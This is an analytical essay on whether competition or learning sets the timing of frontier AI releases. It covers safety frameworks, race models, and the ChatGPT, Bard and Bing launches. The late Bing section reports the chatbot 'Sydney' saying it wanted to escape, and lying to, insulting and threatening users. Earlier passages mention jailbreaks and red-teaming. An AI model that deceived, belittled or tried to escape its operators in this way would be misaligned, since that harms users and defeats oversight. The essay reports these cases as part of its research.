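# Competition and Learning in the Timing of Frontier AI Releases

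## What sets a release date, and how competition can be told from learning

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and have released one after another since OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Their reasons for choosing each release date are disputed.

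Developers mostly say that they release in order to learn. Under this learning rationale, what a release will teach about risks, uses or safeguards justifies it. OpenAI calls its practice iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that lessons from the use of one improve the safety of the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that capability grows by steps, so experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next. It also argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because real use exposes threats and gives society time to adapt.

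Critics think that rivals, investors and product calendars set the dates. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, the others face pressure to respond with their own releases, often sacrificing planned safety evaluations. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable, and compared them to car makers and chemical companies. That is one person's forecast, but OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), also warns of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

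Some critics go further and call the talk of learning a post hoc rationale, meaning a reason that a company first gave after a decision, or gave earlier but didn't act on. For example, a company can sincerely write in January that it releases models in order to learn, and still pick its March launch date by watching a competitor.

### From the end of training to the launch

The end of training can be hard to pinpoint. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and is then trained to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and may keep adjusting the model until shortly before launch.

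Testing overlaps with this. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before people outside the company can use it. In red teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and reduce the faults. The company's safety framework is its written policy on which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such process. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological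 weapon. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards reduce the risk enough, and a second document, the Safeguards Report, must show that they do. The panel then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy the model and can decide without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. At launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

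These rules date from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a life cycle of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with protections for each stage.

If the launch is fixed for the 20th of the month and the further training overruns, the final checkpoint arrives late, and outside testers either get only a few days with it or test an earlier one. Testing early checkpoints can still be useful. For GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) drew on more than 70 external experts and turned the weaknesses of earlier checkpoints into tests for later ones. But a result from an earlier checkpoint is only indirect evidence about the released model.

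Time pressure affects the slow tests most. Automated evaluations can run quickly on each new version, but a laboratory study of biological risk cannot. The 2025 framework makes the automated tests compulsory and leaves the deep dives largely to the panel's discretion, so the slowest part of the process is also the easiest to drop. OpenAI said it emphasized automated testing because it was releasing models more often, and the framework sets no minimum number of days for any step. If a serious fault is found in the last week, retraining the model means testing it again, so the developer is tempted to add a filter, narrow the access or accept the risk instead. OpenAI had already acknowledged in May 2024 that it would need "additional time for safety testing before major launches".

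### Releasing at all, and releasing on a given day

Much of the debate over motives confuses a company's decision to release a model with its decision about when to release it. Learning is a reason to release models at all, because if public use uncovers faults that laboratories miss, keeping every model private has a safety drawback. But it rarely explains a particular date, since the company would learn nearly the same things by releasing three weeks later. A competitor's plans can explain the date without explaining why the company releases models in the first place. Executives may therefore sincerely hold both motives, and evidence for one does little to refute the other.

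Learning does sometimes favour an early release date. If training of the next model starts in a month, for example, lessons that arrive two months from now will come too late to shape it. A developer that releases early for this reason should be able to point to its training schedule.

The learning rationale also has limits. OpenAI acknowledges that some future models may be fit only for controlled settings or trusted users, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Developers can also learn from a model's use without releasing it publicly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. This is good evidence that developers learn things from use that they do not learn from tests.

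### Why a rival shortens testing

A firm that weighs costs against benefits keeps testing as long as another week of testing is worth more to it than the delay costs. The figures in this example are invented. Each week of testing is worth half as much as the one before, because it finds fewer new faults. When no competitor is close to launching, a week's delay costs the firm $3 million in lost sales. The firm then hears that a competitor is close to launching. It estimates a 40 per cent chance of that launch in any given week and a loss of $15 million if it comes second, which adds an expected $6 million to the cost of each week's delay.

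| Week of testing | Value of that week | Cost of delay, quiet market | Cost of delay, rival expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The firm tests for three weeks before launching if it expects no rival, but for only one week if it expects one, which means giving up testing worth 12. The model, its faults and the firm's concern for safety are the same in both cases.

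Suppose that, in the example, half the value of testing is harm spared to outsiders, which the firm does not count. The weeks of testing are then worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 to the firm, so it tests for two weeks in the quiet market and not at all when it expects a rival. With the original values and no rival, suppose instead that each week of earlier public use teaches lessons worth 2. Each week of delay then loses the firm 5, and it tests for two weeks instead of three. A sincere belief in learning therefore shortens testing too. Timing distinguishes it from competition, because learning adds about the same amount to the loss from every week of delay, while an expected launch adds a great deal to the loss from a few particular weeks.

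A rival does not always speed up a release. Once the rival has launched, a developer can no longer be first, and in the example the cost of waiting drops back to 3 unless customers are leaving. A competitor's embarrassing failure might also make another week of testing look more valuable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition need not reduce safety, since liability and the rewards for reliable products encourage it, and that the effect of competition has to be established in each setting.

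Still, the basic mechanism is an old one in economics. High stakes normally favour waiting, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that waiting is worth less when the winner gains a sizeable advantage, because whoever waits may come second. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed common safety standards, which they say would prevent more careful companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage.

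The best-known formal treatment is starker. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability $c$ at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A number $e$, for enmity, measures how much a team minds another's success: at 0 it is indifferent, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, trimming safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. The same cut costs $\varepsilon/n$ in added risk. The two balance at

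$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety where that fraction exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

With $\mu$ and $e$ both at 1, the risk of disaster is one in two with two teams and four in five with five teams. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk. If the two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from a half to two thirds. The result most relevant to launches is that when every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by $e$, up to full safety, so a developer can take every precaution only if it is far enough ahead.

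All this rests on the strong assumptions that there is a single race with one winner and that safety trades directly against speed. The teams also learn nothing from releasing a product, so the model cannot count against the learning rationale. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance over time and watch each other. When the danger is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Both stop by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but racing forever can be an equilibrium if they find out too slowly. Knowing whether a rival has stopped is therefore very different from knowing how strong it is. The danger in this model comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the model is a better guide to pauses in training than to launch dates.

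*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental support. Pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half, which also added to the player's own risk of a setback. The preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose the unsafe move no less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind also led to unsafe moves is weaker, and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The volunteers were not running AI companies, so it would not be safe to read their choices as a forecast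 of any particular launch.

A rival's release can also affect a launch by changing the safeguards a developer requires. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer.

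### Five questions for every release

The same questions apply to each of the launches and delays from 2022 to 2026.

1. What fixed the date? It may have been a finished test, a conference, a contract, a funding round or an executive's order.
2. Did a rival's act, or the expectation of one, move it? This requires some trace of an earlier plan, because a date cannot move unless there was a previous one.
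3. What did the developer mean to learn, and did anyone write it down beforehand? Every release teaches something, so a lesson named only afterwards fits any launch whatever.
4. Could a test result have delayed the launch? If the invitations had gone out before the tests began, the tests probably had little power over the date, though a developer that has cancelled launches before deserves more credit.
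5. Did the developer use the lessons before its next release? If the next model was finished before anyone had studied how people used the last one, the learning rationale was at best an aspiration.

Delays can be analyzed in the same way as rushed releases, since a company may hold a model back because of a test result, or because it is short of computing power and no competitor is close.

### How far to trust the evidence

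Sworn testimony ranks highest here, because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and face questions from the other side. But people testify years later, often in lawsuits in which they have a stake. Internal documents come next, though an email from the week of the decision can be better evidence of what people intended than a recollection under oath.

Company publications rank third. They show what reasons a company wanted people to believe, and they are more credible when they don't flatter it. OpenAI's admission in 2024 that it needed more time for testing did not flatter the company and is easy to believe. Its later statement, reported by InfoCom, that pausing the training of its most capable models hurt its competitive position is also plausible, but it presents the company as willing to make sacrifices.

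Press reports come next. A named source risks their reputation if the account is wrong, and readers can consider what that person was in a position to know. Anonymous sources may know more, but nobody outside the newsroom can judge their motives, so their accounts are stronger evidence when several people confirm them independently or a document later supports them.

Close release dates alone are the weakest evidence of competition. If four rivals each launched something notable at random, once every 60 days on average (again, invented numbers), the chance of at least one launch within a week either side of any given day would be about 63 per cent, even if no company reacted to another. Launches bunch further because companies attend the same conferences and avoid the same holidays. We also can't tell from two close dates which company moved its launch, if either did. Looking for close dates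 misses real cases too, because a firm can rush to beat a launch that its rival then postpones, leaving the two dates far apart. Close dates become useful evidence when a record shows that a company had planned a different day and changed it after hearing about its rival's launch.

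## ChatGPT, November 2022: a launch decided in about two weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on 30 November 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an improved version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. OpenAI had also trained a stronger successor, GPT-4, but was still holding it back. Reporters who have since reconstructed the launch decision from interviews agree on the deadline of about two weeks, but give several reasons for it.

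### The order to launch

The most specific account is in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). According to Hao, OpenAI's executives heard rumours that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, would soon release a chatbot. They decided to release their own within two weeks, using GPT-3.5, instead of waiting for GPT-4. But Anthropic had no imminent launch planned. Hao drew on correspondence, documents and more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees. OpenAI refused to cooperate with the book, so her account of the executives' reasoning comes mostly from other people.

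An earlier report, Kevin Roose's New York Times column of 3 February 2023, supports much of this. Picciano (2023) reprinted it in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose wrote that an executive told staff in mid-November to release a free chatbot in two weeks, and that they did it in thirteen days. Three people with inside knowledge told him that the plan until then had been to release GPT-4 in early 2023, with a few chatbots that would let people try it. The executives changed their minds because some feared that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and because they thought feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. OpenAI declined to comment.

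Roose does not name Anthropic as the rival. But he was writing only nine weeks after the launch, and his sources gave both a flattering and an unflattering reason for OpenAI's decision, so they seem less likely to have held a grudge. Some of them may also have talked to Hao, so the two accounts may not be independent. Together they are still decent evidence that OpenAI had planned to release its first public chatbot in early 2023 and moved the release up to November 2022.

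OpenAI's executives have given other explanations on the record. In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn (2023) that early testers had not taken to the chatbot because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data. It released the general chatbot "almost as a Hail Mary". A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by Willison (2025), adds that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn and changed course in November, after tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z that OpenAI had decided to spend six months on the safety of GPT-4, and in the meantime wanted to give ChatGPT to researchers, whose feedback would make GPT-4 safer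 and more reliable.

All of this is compatible with the rumour. OpenAI had an unused chatbot because the expert chatbots had failed, and it had a gap to fill because GPT-4 took a long time to prepare. Murati's account also gives a reason to hurry, since feedback that arrived in December could still influence GPT-4, while feedback from chatbots launched alongside GPT-4 would have come too late. OpenAI could therefore cite a real development schedule as a reason for the timing.

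But this argument supports launching before GPT-4 more than it supports launching in two weeks. If GPT-4 was due in, say, late February, OpenAI would have lost two of about thirteen weeks of feedback by launching on 14 December instead of 30 November. The fear that somebody else would launch first is the only reason on record for not waiting those two weeks.

Fundraising may also have influenced the launch date. OpenAI was raising a large investment round at the time, and Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would invest as much as $10 billion. Kahn mentions this suspicion, along with OpenAI's reply that the timing was a coincidence. Nobody with knowledge of the decision has publicly tied the date to the round, so the suspicion is based on little more than the two events happening close together.

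### What OpenAI said on the day

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it was introducing ChatGPT "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Under the heading "Iterative deployment", OpenAI described the release as the latest step in that practice. It said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that it would apply lessons from ChatGPT to more capable systems. VentureBeat (2022) quoted from this section on launch day, so OpenAI did not add it after the chatbot became famous.

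The post also asked users to report harmful answers that came up in ordinary use, cases where the content filter blocked too much or too little, and risks OpenAI had not thought of. Users could do so through a form in the chat window, and a feedback contest offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's paid services. The post didn't say what findings would lead OpenAI to restrict or withdraw the chatbot, but the company had written down its aims and set up a way to pursue them before the chatbot had any public users.

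This rules out the crudest charge against OpenAI, that it thought of learning only after ChatGPT succeeded. It does not settle whether learning influenced the decision to launch, because OpenAI published the post about two weeks after its executives made that decision. The company had also been writing about lessons from deployment since at least March 2022, so its staff could have added the passage from habit. The best evidence that executives had feedback in mind when they decided is Roose's column. It relies on the same unnamed people who described the fear of rivals, so it would be inconsistent to believe them about only one of the two motives.

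Murati remembered the original aim as getting feedback from researchers, but OpenAI invited everyone in its post. The company could have reached researchers with a closed trial, as it had already done with its testers. But that would not have put OpenAI ahead of a rival's public chatbot, and it would have taught the company less about how ordinary people use a chatbot.

### A model that developers already had

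The technology behind ChatGPT was already available. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what their users want, said that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build models into their own software. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had given developers another GPT-3.5 model two days before the launch. John Schulman, a cofounder who worked on ChatGPT, said that its abilities were similar to those of its predecessors on standard benchmarks. The main difference was that ChatGPT was easier to use.

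Staff concluded that the launch added little risk. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said they "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", since GPT-3.5 was already in use and they considered it safe enough. The argument is reasonable as far as the model's abilities go, because somebody determined to misuse GPT-3.5 could already have paid for access.

It works less well for harms that depend on how many people use a system and how easily they can use it. Within two months, Kahn reported that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers because wrong but plausible ones were overwhelming the site. School districts in New York City, Baltimore and Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT on their networks. GPT-3.5 could have written the same answers and essays a month earlier, but few pupils had an API account. Comparing the two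 models' outputs would also have missed the effect on competitors, such as Google's declaration of a "code red".

The argument about risk also limits what OpenAI could expect to learn. If the models were nearly the same and developers had used them for months, another release would not teach much about what GPT-3.5 could do. What OpenAI lacked was experience of the general public in open-ended conversation. Size helps here, because rare faults need many conversations to show up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a certain fault appears in one conversation out of every 10,000. If 200 testers hold 20 conversations each, the chance that any of them sees it is

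$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{4000} \approx 0.33$$

With 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is above 99.99 per cent, and it should appear about ten times. A public release two weeks later would be just as likely to reveal such a fault.

OpenAI's staff had anticipated only some of the problems that followed the launch. Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and that better choices in collecting the training data might have reduced the problem. Agarwal and Leike both said that OpenAI had already known about jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its restrictions, although ChatGPT's popularity made such problems much more urgent.

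OpenAI acted on what it found, and by early March 2023 it had updated ChatGPT several times. Staff reviewed the worst examples that users had posted or sent in, and added jailbreaks to the model's training and test data. They also had one chatbot attack another and trained ChatGPT on the attacks that succeeded. This is good evidence that OpenAI learned from the release, whatever determined its timing.

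### A launch for 100,000 people

A company planning a big commercial launch would normally set a price and make sure it had enough servers. ChatGPT was free, and Hao reports that OpenAI prepared servers for 100,000 users. An Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was also 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days.

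The pool is thin evidence by itself because only one employee described it, but others remembered similar expectations. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention, which fits the highest guess well. Some employees told Roose that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might bore people. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped that year, and Meta had taken down another system, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have planned to make money quickly. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, and each free conversation added to the company's costs. OpenAI didn't announce a paid subscription until February 2023.

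Some evidence, however, suggests that the people building ChatGPT were thinking about products, even if the company called the release a research preview. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, ChatGPT's first engineering manager describes a small team that worked like a young start-up and looked for "product-market fit", the point at which a product meets a real demand. Engineers, designers and researchers shared a room with Brockman and tried out product ideas.

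Low expectations are therefore good evidence against a planned commercial launch, but weak evidence against competition. A company may want to be first for its reputation, or to keep a rival from upstaging the launch of its next model, even if it doesn't expect a large audience. Roose's sources described this sort of worry about being upstaged. But executives who expected a modest audience probably did not think they were competing for the whole market.

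### Tests before the launch

The two weeks ran from the order to the launch, but most of the work on the chatbot was done before that. Schulman told Heaven that testers had been using earlier versions for a few months and liked them. Brockman also described a trial, but less favorably. Before the launch, OpenAI's staff and outside groups did some red teaming, and trusted users sent in feedback. The testers found unwanted outputs, all of which GPT-3.5 produced as well.

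To meet OpenAI's standard for release, ChatGPT only had to be better than the company's existing models, such as InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, in factual accuracy and other aspects of safety. It seemed "a bit more factual and safe" in what Schulman called "our limited evaluations", and the team went ahead. A clearly worse result could in principle have stopped the launch, but it was never likely because ChatGPT was closely related to InstructGPT, with extra training in conversation. None of the accounts mentions a finding that came close to changing the date.

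Murati recalled in the a16z interview that the week before the launch, staff worried that ChatGPT was not good enough. OpenAI launched anyway, accepting that ChatGPT would sometimes state falsehoods convincingly or follow harmful instructions, as the post warned. On the first day, a user got it to write a story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass.

Leike remembered "everybody at OpenAI" sitting down to try to break the model. According to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Both accounts can be roughly true if Leike was speaking loosely, but the second fits a company that had not treated the launch as a company-wide test of its readiness.

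### The directors and the trial

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had ultimate control of the company, does not seem to have had a say in the decision to launch ChatGPT. The evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk cofounded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. Three former directors testified about ChatGPT when the case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

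Helen Toner said in a recorded deposition that the board found out about the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) summarizes a recorded deposition in which Tasha McCauley listed the launch among the things Altman had failed to tell the directors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Altman and Brockman were on the board, so the complaint is that the outside directors were not told.

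None of the three was a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley were on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In October 2023, Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a release and criticized the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* describes the quarrel with Altman that followed. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies. She had also been a plaintiff in the case but withdrew before the trial, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Their agreement on a simple fact is still fairly convincing, since they were under oath and an email to the board would have refuted them.

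OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that its mission had not changed, that a nonprofit still controlled it, and that Musk had sued late to damage a competitor. Altman rejected the wider attack on his character, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports. When Musk's lawyer asked him about former colleagues' criticisms, he repeatedly said that he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Neither report includes a specific reply about the ChatGPT launch.

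On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, and that Musk said he would appeal. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the judge told Musk's lawyer there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Because that finding was about the deadline for suing, the court did not have to decide whether the directors were right about ChatGPT or why OpenAI launched it when it did.

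The executives' silence towards the board seems to be weak evidence of their motive. They might have skipped the board to save time if they were rushing to beat Anthropic, but they also might not have thought of telling it if they saw a free demo of an old model as a minor event. Toner said she was used to the board not being informed, so the silence may have been normal for OpenAI. Suppose the executives would have kept quiet nine times in ten if they were racing, and eight times in ten if they thought they were running a small research trial. Their silence would then raise the odds that they were racing by only an eighth.

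McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure, which she had understood as a defence against investor pressure, depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Directors who learned of the launch from social media had no chance to stop it or ask for another month of testing, which left the decision with the executives who had set the date.

### When the rumour is false

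If Hao is right, OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic had not planned. This doesn't weaken the case that competition set the date, because executives act on what they believe about a rival. Even a small perceived chance of a rival launch can shorten testing. In the earlier invented example, the firm drops its third week of testing once it thinks the chance of a rival launch in any given week is above one in fifteen, and its second week once that chance is above one in three.

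A false rumour is also more wasteful than a true one. The firm in the example gave up testing worth $12 million because it expected a rival. If no rival was coming, it saved only $6 million in ordinary delay costs and would have done better to wait.

Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, and was holding it back. Such restraint can slow a rival only if the rival knows about it, and the rumour at OpenAI was that Anthropic was not holding back. Had OpenAI known the truth, it might still not have returned completely to its old plan, since Roose's sources mentioned more than one rival company and OpenAI would still have wanted feedback for GPT-4. But it would no longer have had the most specific reason anyone has given for launching in two weeks.

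## Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, early 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google already had a comparable language model, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but had let only selected outsiders try. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, to the public. By then Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

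| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains on Microsoft's support forum about an abusive chatbot called Sydney |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December | Google's leaders declare a "code red" |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and gives it to selected testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches the new Bing to a limited group |
| 8 February | Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fall after Reuters reports an error in a Bard advertisement |
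| 17 February | Microsoft limits Bing conversations to five turns |
| 22 February | Microsoft extends the chatbot to smartphones |
| Mid-March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing has been using it |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

### Google's code red

About four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained the company's caution to the Associated Press. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying "not at this stage" on whether Google should let people produce text in bulk without controls. He said this before OpenAI's executives had ordered the launch of ChatGPT, so he was not offering an excuse for Google's coming second.

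In December, Google's leaders declared a code red, an internal order to put one urgent goal ahead of other work. The best account of what followed is a Bloomberg investigation, published in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. The workers said the leaders became willing to take more risk and decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

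That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that checked products against the company's AI principles. Google scored products in several categories for release readiness. Gennai told the group that Google might have to compromise to release products faster. Child safety would still need a score of 100 per cent, but for fairness, or reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Her remarks are unusually direct evidence that a competitor's release lowered a launch standard. Bloomberg does not give Bard's own score, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bard would have failed a stricter standard.

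O'Brien notes that around the end of January, CNBC reported on a memo in which Google told an AI team to prioritize "a response to ChatGPT." Few documents in these cases refer to a rival so explicitly.

### From the announcement to the public opening

At the start of February, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors on an earnings call that the public would get the company's latest AI "very soon". He announced Bard on 6 February. Bove (2023) reports in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Google gave it first to "trusted testers" and promised to open it to the public "in the coming weeks".

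An advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. After Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day, losing about $100 billion of market value. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake, to Microsoft's launch the day before, or to both. If the mistake was the main cause, the fall shows that a careless launch can sharply reduce a company's market value. Google still released Bard six weeks later.

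Google's staff were also worried. In February, one employee's message to an internal group began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed. Shortly before the public opening, Google asked employees to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death.

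In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

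Both sides agree that the reviewers thought Bard was unready and that more senior people launched it anyway with extra precautions, but they disagree about who made the decision. Senior leaders are supposed to weigh a reviewer's objection against other considerations, so overruling one isn't damning by itself. But two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary at Google, so the reviewers had little formal power to delay a launch.

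A harsher account appeared about a year later, after Google had renamed Bard as Gemini. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former high-level employee claims that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before sending them to more senior staff. The former employee also says that some staff, worried by early results, asked to examine the data behind Bard and were refused on the grounds that "we are losing to ChatGPT". Gennai argued in defence that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not normally go through those review steps. Google called the claims old, inaccurate and the view of one person.

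If the story about the data is true, it is the clearest case of ChatGPT leading Google to cut a particular test short. But its only source is an unnamed and plainly angry person, who also said that many of the reviewers had no technical background. That would give Google's leaders some reason to discount the reviewers' conclusion.

### Bing's launch and its limits

Microsoft was much more open about competing. When Satya Nadella, its chief executive, presented the new Bing on 7 February, he said a race was starting that day and Microsoft would move fast. He told The Verge he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. But he was promoting a product, and his remarks better explain why Microsoft wanted a chatbot in its search engine than why it launched one on 7 February.

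Microsoft's launch demonstration also contained errors, which the researcher Dmitri Brereton found by checking the chatbot's answers against company accounts. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing had given the clothing company Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9 per cent instead of 3.9, and its sales forecast as a rise instead of a decline. Google and Microsoft could both have caught their chatbots' mistakes by checking public sources.

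The chatbot's behaviour in conversation caused more alarm. It told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It insulted other users, lied to them and sulked. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model and produce a tone the company had not intended.

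Within ten days of the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports, and the chatbot began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on 22 February that Microsoft was already extending the chatbot to phones. By mid-March the waiting list had almost disappeared, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft thus dealt with the fault by restricting how the chatbot could be used, while still opening it to many more people.

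### A fault that users in India had already reported

Microsoft presented Bing's problems as part of learning from use. ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress* reports that the company called the first week a learning experience that was helping it improve the product. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, telling Axios that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

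But a user in India had reported very similar behavior in November. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post on Microsoft's support forum in which the user, named Deepa Gupta, said that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman's magazine could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but the post predates the scandal by almost three months and describes a chatbot with the same name and manner. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the chatbot was.

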